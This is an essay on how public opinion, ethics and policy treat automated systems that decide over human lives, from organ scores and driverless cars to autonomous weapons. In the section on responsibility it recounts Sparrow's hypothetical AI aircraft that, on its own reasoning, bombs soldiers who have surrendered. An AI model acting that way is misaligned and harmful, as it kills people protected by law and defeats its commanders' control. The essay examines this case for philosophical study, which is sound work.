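| Ventilator points | patients ranked last | no | varied between plans | records of past patients | states and hospital groups | unclear, since hospitals hardly used them |
| Crisis line queue | texters it ranks too low | only through a privacy policy | nobody | the organisation's own accuracy figures | the organisation | the organisation |
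| Driverless car | passengers and other people on the road | only the passengers | nobody in the last second before a crash | crash rates over millions of miles | state regulators (US) | the company that runs it |
| Autonomous weapon | enemy fighters and civilians | no | a supervisor, if there is one | by the military, with few published results | the armed forces | disputed |

Of the people these systems endanger, only defibrillator patients and car passengers agree to the risk. If everyone endangered had to consent, most of the civilian systems would be unacceptable too. Weapons differ in their purpose, which is to do harm, and in who can complain. A pedestrian in San Francisco can vote, sue the company or write to the state regulator, while a foreign civilian can rarely take similar action against the army that sends a drone.

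### The routes into use

A regulator judges whether an implantable defibrillator is safe and effective, and then each patient chooses whether to have one. American regulators approved the first model in 1985, five years after surgeons first implanted one.

Organ scores go through public rule-making, at least in the United States. People can usually object before anyone is harmed, but OPTN's board doesn't have to act on objections, and in the lung dispute it voted before people could object. British patients also objected in advance to the liver score's five-year limit, without success.

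Hospitals got sepsis alarms by buying software, and those that already used Epic's electronic records could adopt its sepsis model without waiting for an outside test. Adoption was even simpler at Crisis Text Line, which, as a nonprofit, could order its own queue as it liked. NHS England chose the script for emergency calls, and coroners are among those who have pressed for changes to it after deaths.

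California admitted driverless cars by issuing permits. Residents can complain to a regulator, but they do not vote on whether the cars are allowed. Armed forces approve their own weapons, subject to the law of war and any reporting their parliaments require.

Government trials may soon become another route to acceptance in medicine. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) describes how US federal health agencies are testing AI in patient care that doctors usually provide.

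### How much of this the public agreed to

Many patients don't know whether an algorithm has played a part in their care. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults. Only 16% said their providers had used AI, 37% said they had not, and 46% weren't sure. About half (53%) felt they had little or no say in the matter, and 63% wanted more. These questions were about AI in general, so they may not capture what people think of a sepsis alarm, though patients who have never heard of an alarm can't have agreed to it.

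The same survey found that people wanted a human in charge. According to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), 60% would be uncomfortable if their health care provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, and 30% would be comfortable. Roughly half or more were open to AI analysing scans or laboratory results if a person reviewed its work. People were most resistant to AI in insurance decisions, where 46% wanted no AI involvement and 5% would let AI decide alone.

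People know that driverless cars are in use, and many object to them. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May 2026 poll of 1,112 Americans, found that 31% supported driverless taxis in their own city or town and 51% opposed them, while 71% wanted more regulation of driverless cars. Ardary's *Poll* (2026) found a friendlier mood in Texas, where Waymo already operates, with support for self-driving vehicles and a wish for stronger safety standards.

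The British are even warier. In January, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults whether fully driverless cars should be allowed on the roads; 62% said no and 20% said yes. A June poll for the Greater London Authority found that 42% of Londoners opposed driverless taxis in the city and 29% supported them. Officials in both countries have nevertheless let companies run services or trials, so driverless cars are "accepted" only in the sense that the authorities permit them.

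The best evidence of public agreement concerns organ allocation, though it is limited. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, a 2023 pilot survey of 172 British laypeople, found that 69.2% considered AI acceptable for allocating livers, and 72.7% said it would not make them less likely to donate their own organs. Respondents expected AI to be more consistent and less biased than people, but worried about the "dehumanisation of healthcare". They valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency in a decision-maker more than empathy and being easy to interpret.

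Those respondents came from a website that pays people to take surveys, and they may be more at ease with technology than the average patient. They also judged an idea rather than the score Britain already used, and few people knew at the time how that score affected young adults. In the survey reported in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, support depended heavily on what was being predicted: 92.9% wanted to give priority to patients with a higher predicted chance of survival, and 76.5% wanted to take predicted alcohol use into account, but only 21.2% would have counted a patient's predicted contribution to society.

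### Experiments on machines that make moral decisions

The Moral Machine collected people's views on whom a car should hit, while *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) tested whether people think a machine should be making such decisions at all. Its nine studies used American and Canadian participants from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In most of the studies, each participant read about either a person or a computer making a decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or computer to make it. Most studies had about 240 participants, and the study with two kinds of drone strike had 485.

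| Decision | Person | Computer | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life-and-death decisions while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| The same surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
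| Drone strikes, some successful and some not | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 |

Participants preferred the person every time, even when the decision turned out well, so they weren't simply expecting computers to make worse decisions. The gap for driving is about as large as the gaps for drone strikes. The studies used different people and different stories, so small differences between the rows mean little, but if people objected to machines making life-and-death decisions mainly in war, we would expect a smaller gap for driving.

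Bigman and Gray propose that people think a moral decision requires a mind that can both think and feel. Participants rated the computers middling to low for thinking and almost as low as possible for feeling, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap, though this is a correlation. When the researchers gave the medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its own emotions, participants thought it somewhat more capable of feeling but found its role hardly more acceptable (2.43 compared with 2.29, a difference that could be due to chance). Bigman and Gray suspect that a computer with feelings struck some people as eerie, which may have cancelled out any gain in acceptance.

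Two other changes worked better, one of which was to make the computer an adviser. When 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery, 4 picked the computer, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor with the computer's advice. People may still distrust a computer's advice, though. Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* reports four studies with 2,604 people. Participants expected artificial advisers to care more about the greatest overall good than human advisers do, and they had less trust in advisers with that priority.

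The other was to show that the computer was better. When a doctor and a computer both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% of participants chose the computer, but 72% did when the computer's rate was 95%. This depended on seeing the two side by side. In another study, each participant rated only one of them, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. A 95% success rate then made no significant difference, and participants still rated the computer lower than the doctor (2.49 compared with 2.94).

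### When people support autonomous weapons

Campaigners have long claimed that the public opposes autonomous weapons. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this in a survey and found that a majority of Americans, including a majority of military personnel, opposed them. Carpenter randomly used either "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons" in the questions, in case the first term was scaring people, and still found opposition.

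Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, argued that such surveys leave out the circumstances in which a country would want the weapons. In two survey experiments, Americans were more supportive of developing them after reading that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Horowitz said in a talk that moral qualms went away once adversaries had the technology, according to the Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

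Carpenter and Horowitz then argued about the method on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter argued that the conditions presented in Horowitz's study biased it in favour of the weapons. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that a plain question about autonomous weapons mixes up two opinions, since someone may oppose them because they are weapons and not because they are autonomous. Both have a point, because Carpenter's survey measured people's first reaction, while Horowitz's experiments measured how far arguments of military necessity can change it. A fair test would also include the arguments against the weapons. A later experiment with 999 Americans came closer to this. Opposition depended strongly on whether the weapon was more prone to error than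 one under human control, and there was only limited evidence that concern for human dignity made a difference.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, separated the two opinions that Horowitz had in mind. In January 2026 they asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, to rate six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three of the uses were lethal, and the AI's independence varied within both the lethal and non-lethal groups. In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower and gave the lowest score to a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

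But the average rating for this system fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom (3.89). The question described a defensive system, and a drone that hunts people would probably have scored lower. Support was tied much more closely to people's view of AI in general than to moral principle. Each extra point on a scale of how much good AI does for society went with 0.45 points more support for military AI. The belief that machines must never decide over life and death was barely linked to support across the six uses. It did go with lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system, but the link with a favourable view of AI was about four times as strong.

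### Four popular explanations

If people simply get used to such systems, support should grow with exposure, and there are some signs of this for driverless cars. In September 2025, 25% of Americans were enthusiastic about them, according to YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), and the following May 32% were. In May the share was also higher in the West, where most of Waymo's early cities are, than in the Northeast (39% compared with 25%). London has had a driverless railway since 1987, and most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*. But familiarity with the cars on the street isn't enough. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had recently used a driverless taxi, and most doubted the taxis' safety.

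In medicine, by contrast, familiarity seems to have reduced acceptance. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% of American adults were open to AI in their health care, down from 52% in 2024, although 51% had relied on AI for an important health decision without consulting a professional. In the Pew survey, 45% of adults under 30 expected AI to make patients' health outcomes worse, up from 29% in 2022.

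Better results can't explain much of the acceptance either. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, yet in YouGov's May poll only 7% of Americans thought riding in a driverless car was safer than riding with an average driver, and 65% thought the opposite. Bigman and Gray's last two studies suggest a reason, since most people never see the two crash rates side by side. Results matter more to regulators and doctors, who do compare them, though hospitals bought sepsis alarms without good evidence that they worked.

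People most consistently ask for a human who can step in. This preference appears in the answers to Pew's questions on medical AI, among the 64 people who wanted a doctor with a computer's advice, and in the nine-country survey on weapons. Londoners were also more comfortable with self-driving trains if a member of staff was on board. Yet defibrillators, driverless cars and crisis line queues are all in daily use without anyone able to step in at the decisive moment.

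Organised campaigns are the best explanation for why governments treat weapons differently. Human Rights Watch and other groups started campaigning before most of the weapons existed, and they objected to the idea itself of a machine choosing whom to kill. Patient groups have fought over the weights in a liver or lung score and over who may see a crisis line's data, but few have objected to ranking by algorithm as such. Patients could not organise against a sepsis alarm they didn't know about. The campaigns have brought weapons more scrutiny but have not kept them out of use. When Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, the US Navy had already carried the Phalanx on its ships for 33 years.

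## Whether the moral objections to autonomous weapons also apply to civilian systems

Campaigning has led governments to treat autonomous weapons differently from civilian systems, but that doesn't settle whether governments are right to do so. Some objections to the weapons are practical, such as the worry that software will mistake a farmer for a fighter, and better software could resolve them. Philosophers have concentrated on objections that would remain even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The best known are that nobody would be responsible for the deaths, that a machine's decision to kill is an affront to human dignity, and that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons.

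### Nobody to hold responsible

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime, but Sparrow argues that here there is nobody to charge. This version of the argument is condensed from a summary by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*:

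1. It is wrong to wage war unless someone can fairly answer for the deaths of the enemies it kills.
2. Neither the programmers of an autonomous weapon nor the commander who sends it out can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
3. The weapon cannot answer for them either.
4. There is no other plausible candidate.
5. So it is wrong to wage war with autonomous weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise as the minimum respect owed to the people an army kills. He argues that killing them without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why.

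The second premise depends on the weapon's independence. A weapon that learns from experience may do things its programmers neither intended nor foresaw, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts responsibility for shells that land in the wrong place, but Sparrow argues that a shell, unlike an autonomous weapon, doesn't choose its target. The more a weapon chooses for itself, the less its commander controls the result. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own but don't understand their actions well enough to deserve punishment.

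As for the third premise, a machine could be held responsible only if it could be punished, which would require it to suffer in a way that people take seriously. But a machine like that would have the moral standing of a soldier, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would achieve nothing. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes part of this, arguing that because military robots will sometimes make mistakes, engineers have good reason to build robots that understand and respond to blame. Blaming a robot might help to correct it, but would not give the victims' relatives anyone who deserved the blame.

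The second premise is the weakest. MacIntosh (2017) argues that people who use a system to start a harmful chain of events are accountable for it, as a mastermind is, whether the system is made up of people or instruments. An officer who releases a weapon knowing that nobody can predict what it will attack has acted recklessly. A court can punish that decision even though the officer did not choose each victim.

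A smaller gap in responsibility remains when the officer took every reasonable precaution and the weapon still killed the wrong people. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in any war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but objects to weapons that make such deaths the norm. Sparrow did not apply the argument to the weapons of 2007, which seemed no different in this respect from other long-range weapons that may miss.

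### The affront to dignity

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, helped to found a committee of academics that campaigns for limits on military robots. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, separates the question of whether a computer could decide as well as a soldier from the question of whether it ought to decide at all. The argument against letting it decide is roughly this:

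1. Killing a person is legitimate only if someone has considered whether it is justified in that particular case.
2. Considering this takes human judgment, which no rule or calculation can replace.
3. An autonomous weapon kills without anyone making that judgment.
4. So its killings are illegitimate, however accurate it is.

To support the second premise, Asaro points to the rule that soldiers may attack civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidance, a civilian's act counts as taking part only if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A farmer who shoots at soldiers to support the enemy meets these conditions and one who shoots to stop them from unlawfully attacking his family does not, though the two may look the same to a sensor.

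Asaro compares the decision to kill to a trial. No law foresees every case, so a defendant has the right to question whether a rule fits their case and to appeal to another person's understanding. Putting a person in the loop is not enough, because an untrained person who presses a button to approve a stream of targets may be no better than an automaton.

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, asked states to pause the development of autonomous weapons. He argued that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death (JURIST, *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, 2013). He also said, "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*).

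Heyns's report to the UN Human Rights Council is less one-sided. It notes that robots would not kill out of panic or revenge, would not rape, and could hold their fire until someone shot at them. If they obeyed the law of war better than soldiers, there might even be a duty to use them. Such a duty is hard to reconcile with Asaro's conclusion that killings by robots are always illegitimate.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy, but concedes that the strongest form of this argument works only if the robot is the killer. If a commander kills by means of the weapon, what counts as respect is largely a matter of convention. A reply, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the line between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory.

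Skerker and colleagues look for a firmer basis in the relationship between enemy soldiers. On their account, people who join an army tacitly give enemy soldiers permission to attack them within the law of war, and gain the same permission in return. The account leaves aside the harder case of conscripts. A person can give this permission only to someone who can bear duties, which requires understanding what a human life is worth. A machine can't understand this because it has no life to lose and no plans of its own. The enemy officer can't pass the permission on to a machine either, just as an accountant who may see a client's papers may not send them to another firm.

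This explains why a soldier might be wronged by an autonomous weapon that obeys every rule. It also explains why a missile launched from a submarine is different, because an officer chose its target. Skerker and colleagues concede that a simple autonomous weapon may be only a tool in its user's hands. Their argument therefore depends on when picking targets from a class that an officer has approved becomes a decision of the machine's own. (One of the three admits to not finding death by robot any worse than death at the hands of a terrorist.)

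### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser developed the third objection in 2015. Their example, which Dombrovszki quotes, is a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion. He obeys every order and every law of war and kills scores of enemy soldiers, but their suffering never counts for him as a reason not to do something. Purves and colleagues argue that anyone troubled by sending him to war should be equally troubled by sending a machine:

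1. Anyone who decides to kill in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness.
3. Machines have none of these.
4. So there is something wrong with a machine's decision to kill, even when the target is legitimate.

They don't conclude that armies must never use such weapons, because a large enough saving of lives could outweigh the wrong.

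For their first premise, Purves and colleagues start from the long-held view in just war theory that a state must go to war with the right intention, and they apply it to each soldier's decisions. They borrow an example to show that motives change the worth of an act. Giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, but giving her flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. Dombrovszki doubts that the idea extends to soldiers, because commanders are responsible for orders and it may be enough for commanders to have the right intention.

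Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that the objection can instead support autonomous weapons. Soldiers sometimes kill out of hatred, which machines never do. Young therefore prefers machines that cannot act for the wrong reasons to ordinary soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Only ideal soldiers would be better, and even then machines might be preferable if they saved lives.

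The strength of this reply depends on how much bad motives matter. Suppose that soldiers do 80 of every 100 killings for the right reasons and 20 out of hatred, while a machine does all 100 for no reason. The soldiers act for the right reasons four times as often as out of hatred, so the machine is preferable only if hatred makes a killing worse by more than four times as much as the right reasons make it better.

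Purves and Jenkins accepted part of the problem in their later paper with Skerker, writing that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, concern about motives would favour machines. Their new argument about permission avoids this difficulty because it requires only that a killer be *able* to act for moral reasons, and a hateful soldier has that ability but fails to use it.

### The parity argument

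*Autonomy Is the New Black*, a paper from the Canadian Forces College, observes that people who write about driverless cars ask how to program them ethically, whereas those who write about weapons ask whether it is ethical to make them autonomous at all. It suggests that the debates diverged because of the greater potential for harm, the consumer market for cars and public perception. Dombrovszki considers this a double standard. The claim that the objections apply equally to accepted civilian systems is the *parity argument*:

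1. The objections to autonomous weapons apply to driverless cars as well.
2. Few people think these objections are a reason to ban driverless cars.
3. So either they are no reason to ban the weapons, or they are a reason to ban the cars too.

Dombrovszki begins with the practical objections. Hackers could take over a self-driving car as well as a weapon, and the car is surrounded by civilians. Recognising a police officer who is directing traffic may be as hard as recognising a soldier in uniform. Cars also have the same responsibility gap, because a car can't answer for a death and ethicists disagree about whether the manufacturer or the owner should. But writers on cars treat the gap as a problem to solve, while many writers on war treat it as a reason for a ban. The objection that weapons can't act for the right reasons applies to cars too, since a car that has to hit one of two people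 understands no more about morality than a weapon does.

Anderson and Waxman (2015) make the same comparison in *Similar Ethical Dilemmas for Autonomous Weapon Systems and Autonomous Self-Driving Cars*. American law does not require drivers to steer into a wall and die to spare a school bus, but a programmer can decide in advance that a car will do so. Machines outside war will therefore also have to choose whom to endanger. Anderson and Waxman expect that people who come to trust driverless cars will demand the same technology in war if it reduces harm, and they think the matter depends largely on how well the systems work. Their argument answers the practical objections but not the other three, which are meant to hold however well the weapons work.

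Purves and colleagues anticipated that their argument against autonomous weapons might also apply to self-driving cars. They replied that cars have peaceful purposes and rarely make lethal choices, whereas weapons make them regularly. They added that if the argument did count against cars, they would accept that, since any machine that makes such serious decisions should have to meet a high standard.

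Dombrovszki answers that killing enemy soldiers is legitimate in war, so only wrongful deaths should count, which makes the difference in numbers slight. This misses the point of the sociopath example, in which every victim is a legitimate target. A better answer is that these decisions are not rare, because the software in many driverless cars weighs small risks to people's lives many times a second. On the question of purpose, Dombrovszki says that an army may use a weapon to protect innocent people and end a war sooner. That is true, but the weapon does this by killing, whereas nobody dies when a driverless car works perfectly.

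Dombrovszki leaves out the dignity objection, but Asaro had already suggested that similar arguments might apply outside war, to automated decisions to deny people health care, arrest them or evict them. The objection fits some medical cases well. British liver patients who ranked low on the score could not appeal, so they had no way to question whether the rule fit their case, a right Asaro considers essential to justice.

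But respect for people can require opposite things in the two settings. A soldier can legitimately kill someone only for a reason that concerns that person, such as the fact that he is shooting, whereas a system that allocates livers or road risk needs a rule that is fair to people who have all done nothing wrong. Germany's law on driverless cars forbids them to weigh victims by personal characteristics when a death is unavoidable. A weapon that ignored differences between people in the same way would be indiscriminate, which the law of war prohibits. A general rule can therefore respect everyone on a waiting list and still not justify killing a particular person.

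The parity argument does not settle whether to resolve the inconsistency by accepting autonomous weapons or by rejecting comparable civilian systems. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that each side bears the burden of proof on some issues and that supporters of a ban have not yet met theirs.

### Eggert on duties, judgment and redress

The parity argument is simplest if the same moral rules cover people, cars and weapons. The philosopher Linda Eggert questions whether they do in a 2023 article on "autonomised harming". The term means harm that results when an algorithm decides whether to hurt someone and whom.

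One person's right not to be harmed normally corresponds to other people's duty not to harm them. A machine can't understand duties and so has none, which makes it unclear how it could violate anyone's rights. Eggert calls this problem *agency without duties*. Often the solution is that a designer or user breached a duty, but a machine might act so independently that nobody did. Eggert considers three ways to describe such a case:

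- The victim was unlucky, like someone whom lightning strikes. But a person killed by a driverless car seems to have a claim to redress that a victim of lightning lacks.
- The machine violated the victim's rights although it is not a moral agent. Judith Jarvis Thomson held a view of this kind, and critics objected that a falling boulder could then violate rights too.
- Engineers can program the machine to behave as if it had duties. But following a moral rulebook is not the same as understanding why the rules matter.

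Eggert finds none of these satisfactory and argues instead that machines lack *moral receptiveness*, the capacity to notice that a situation raises a moral issue, reason about it even when the issue is new, and care about getting it right. Eggert argues that people owe it to one another to leave moral judgments to those who have this capacity, which is why a society would not appoint psychopaths as judges. The argument matters a great deal for a prison sentence and not at all for sorting recycling, but Eggert does not say where between the two it starts to matter.

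The civilian cases suggest one place to draw the line, which is whether people can make the moral decision beforehand and leave the machine to apply it. An implantable defibrillator (ICD) decides whether a rhythm looks like fibrillation, which is not a moral question. Whether to keep shocking a dying patient is a moral question, and it is for the patient and doctors to decide. The moral judgments in an organ score are in its weights, which a board chose. Deciding beforehand is much harder for a drone looking for fighters in a town, because whether a particular farmer has joined the fighting depends on facts that nobody knows until the drone finds him.

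Eggert also argues that the rules for machines should differ from those for people. Drivers may put their own lives before a stranger's, but a state must value its citizens equally, so it may have to forbid cars from putting their passengers first. A terrified soldier who shoots an innocent person may have an excuse, but a machine never does, so the rules for weapons should be stricter than those for soldiers. The rules for cars and weapons should also differ from each other, because cars should minimise harm to everyone, while weapons may attack only people who have made themselves liable to attack. If Eggert is right, holding cars and weapons to different standards is not necessarily a bias.

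On responsibility, Eggert separates punishment from compensation. Punishing people requires that they be to blame, but they can owe compensation without being to blame if they caused the harm, benefited from it, or agreed in advance to pay. A responsibility gap might therefore leave nobody to punish but still leave someone who has to compensate the victims.

A harder problem arises if machines reduce deaths but also make it more difficult to hold anyone to account. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year and courts can hold someone responsible for 80 of the deaths, while driverless cars would kill 20 with nobody to blame. Keeping human drivers for the sake of accountability would mean 80 more deaths a year. Eggert thinks redress has value in itself, so its absence counts against the machines when other things are equal. But Eggert also thinks it would be "fetishistic" to prefer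 more deaths just so that someone is to blame, because the point of people's rights is to protect them from harm in the first place. The importance of redress may still vary from case to case, and the machines may kill different people from those human drivers would have killed.

The same choice could arise in war if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, which no published data yet show.

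### Five proposed differences

Anyone who wants to reject autonomous weapons and keep the civilian systems needs a difference between them. These are five candidates, with a civilian system that lacks each one and a weapon that has it:

| Proposed difference | Civilian system that lacks it | Weapon that has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It aims to save, not to kill | a rule that moves a ventilator from one patient to another | a gun that shoots down rockets |
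| The people at risk benefit or consent | the British liver score, for many young adults | the same gun, for the people it defends |
| Scarcity forces a choice anyway | a driverless car in ordinary traffic | a ship's gun facing several missiles |
| No enemy tries to deceive it | possibly none in the strict sense, but hospitals gamed the early American liver rules | none |
| Courts and regulators stand behind it | a crisis line's queue | none fully |

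Most of the civilian systems aim to save lives, but that aim does not cover all of their effects. For example, taking a ventilator away from one patient to save another counts as killing under German criminal law. Heyns's report lists an American weapons system that automatically destroys incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. These targets have no people inside, so the system needs no judgment about a person, and the dignity and right-reasons objections hardly apply. The moral distinction is therefore between weapons that attack objects and weapons that attack people, which is close to where the Red Cross would draw the line. The distinction is less clear for tanks and aircraft, which are objects with people inside.

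Many civilians are subject to algorithms in peacetime without consenting to them or benefiting from them. Young British adults neither agreed to the liver score's five-year limit nor, as a group, gained from it. A gun that defends a base is easier to justify on these grounds, because it protects many of the people its mistakes would endanger. Civilians in a war zone might also benefit from autonomous weapons that made fewer mistakes than soldiers, and would then have a reason to accept them beforehand, as the German Ethics Commission imagined for cars. But Heyns warns in his report that if such weapons make it easier to start wars, more people could die in total even if each war killed fewer. Dombrovszki replies correctly that any new military advantage could have this effect, but that doesn't make the deaths less likely.

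Scarcity is a good defence of using scores to decide which patients get organs. If ten patients need one liver, nine will go without it whoever chooses, so the algorithm only has to be fair. This defence doesn't cover driverless cars or attacks, because a city could keep the cars out and an army could hold its fire. But when several missiles approach a ship at once, the situation is a kind of triage, because the ship's gun can't shoot at all of them in the same instant and its order of fire may decide which sailors survive.

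Of the differences between weapons and civilian systems, deception has the fewest exceptions. American hospitals gamed the early liver allocation rules, but they wanted the system to favour their own patients, not to make it kill the wrong ones. An enemy wants a weapon to fail and changes tactics until it does. Asaro quotes Paul Scharre, then a Pentagon policy official, who put enemy adaptation first among the reasons autonomous systems will meet situations their designers did not expect. A decoy can fool even a weapon that hunts radar transmitters.

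Dombrovszki's claim that both sides in a war want a clear distinction between fighters and civilians may hold for regular armies, but guerrillas who fight without uniforms depend on blurring it. Deception also makes a weapon's safety record a poor guide to its future safety. Waymo's record helps predict its future safety because pedestrians don't study the software for ways to make it hit someone. This difference is a strong reason to demand more evidence for weapons than for cars, but it concerns accuracy, so it does not support the claim that a machine must never kill.

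The law can close much of the responsibility gap by deciding in advance who pays for harm, without settling whether anyone is to blame. British law makes the insurer pay when a car that was driving itself causes an accident, and Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family although nobody had chosen to kill her. But courts and regulators don't check every civilian system. No regulator approved Crisis Text Line's ranking model, and a texter whom it ranks too low will probably never know.

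Military law offers victims less. The families of foreign civilians cannot bring a claim before an official inquiry like the one into the Patriot batteries. Criminal trials do not solve this either, because, as Asaro points out, they require proof of a guilty mind. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, Asaro later worked on liability rules for autonomous systems in general, from cars to weapons. A state could accept liability for whatever its autonomous weapons do, as British insurers must for autonomous cars. Victims would then have a claim, but they would often have to bring it against the state that attacked them.

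## Principles for AI that decides over human lives

Making states pay for any harm their weapons cause would settle who owes compensation, but not which decisions a machine should make. UNESCO, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Vatican have each answered that question in a few sentences, and the European Union has passed a law that covers part of it.

### What UNESCO, the WHO and the Vatican have declared

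The broadest statement is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), which is voluntary for states. Its best-known sentence is "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." It also calls for "final human determination" where a decision may involve life and death or be hard to reverse, and for humans always to make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment.

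Other passages allow people to cede control "in limited contexts" if that works better, provided that a person or legal entity remains responsible. Human oversight can also mean public oversight, not just supervision by an individual. On that reading, the board that sets the American organ scores already provides some of the oversight UNESCO wants, although nobody approves each ranking.

The first principle of the WHO's 2021 guidance on AI in health is to protect human autonomy, according to UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021). In the 2022 edition from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, this principle requires that people keep "full control" of medical decisions and of health care as a whole, and that a clinician can override an AI system. But the guidance also warns doctors against overrating their own abilities.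 Not using a tool with a proven benefit could cause avoidable deaths, and doctors could deserve blame for them.

In May 2026 WHPA (2026), an international alliance of health professions' associations, asked for similar regulation, under which licensed professionals "retain final clinical authority".

The Vatican's note *Antiqua et nova* (2025), which Pope Francis approved, goes further and holds that decisions about a patient's treatment "should never be delegated to AI". It also rejects using AI to choose who gets treatment mainly by cost or efficiency, and repeats Francis's call for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons.

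Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, released on May 25, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes a passage that would keep lethal force under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) quotes a broader passage that forbids entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. The bishops apply it to autonomous weapons, but its wording is not limited to war.

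### What a literal reading rules out

The table applies the strictest sentences of each text and assumes that every system counts as AI.

| System | UNESCO | WHO | Vatican |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implanted defibrillator | ruled out, unless it is a "limited context" | ruled out, since no clinician can override a shock | ruled out |
| Organ scores | unclear: surgeons can decline, but patients can't move up | unclear, for the same reason | ruled out if efficiency predominates |
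| Sepsis alarm | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Driverless car | ruled out | outside its scope | ruled out if hitting someone is an "irreversible decision" |
| Ship's gun against missiles | ruled out | outside its scope | unclear, since a missile has no crew |
| Drone that hunts people | ruled out | outside its scope | ruled out |

Hardly anyone wants to ban implanted defibrillators. Defenders of these texts could reasonably reply that the patient and doctor made the real decision when they chose the device and its settings. But a commander who chooses a drone's search area, operating time and type of target could also claim to have made the real decision. Allowing the defibrillator while banning the drone requires a further distinction, such as the patient's consent or the drone's purpose.

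All three texts permit the sepsis alarm because a clinician makes every treatment decision. They would therefore permit Epic's first model, which missed two thirds of the sepsis patients in the Michigan test. A rule about who makes the final decision doesn't help a patient for whom no alarm sounds. The WHO guidance also asks for rigorous tests in the settings where an algorithm will be used, and such tests would probably have exposed the model's weakness sooner.

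The definition of AI also matters. In its guidance, the WHO does not count the SOFA score, which many American states planned to use for rationing ventilators, as an AI system, but it does count a newer version called DeepSOFA. A hospital could therefore avoid the WHO's principles by ranking patients with the older score, even though the lowest-ranked patient would lose the ventilator with either score.

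UNESCO also asks that people be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a staff member who can correct it. Young adults in Britain could do neither when the liver score ranked them low, so this less famous request would have changed more in practice.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, but deciding over life and death is not itself a criterion. One entry covers AI that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for police, fire and ambulance crews, or triages emergency patients. Medical software is also high-risk if it needs an outside assessment before sale, which probably includes most trained sepsis alarms. A trained organ score is harder to classify, but might fall under the entry on eligibility for public services.

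High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must manage risks, keep logs, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

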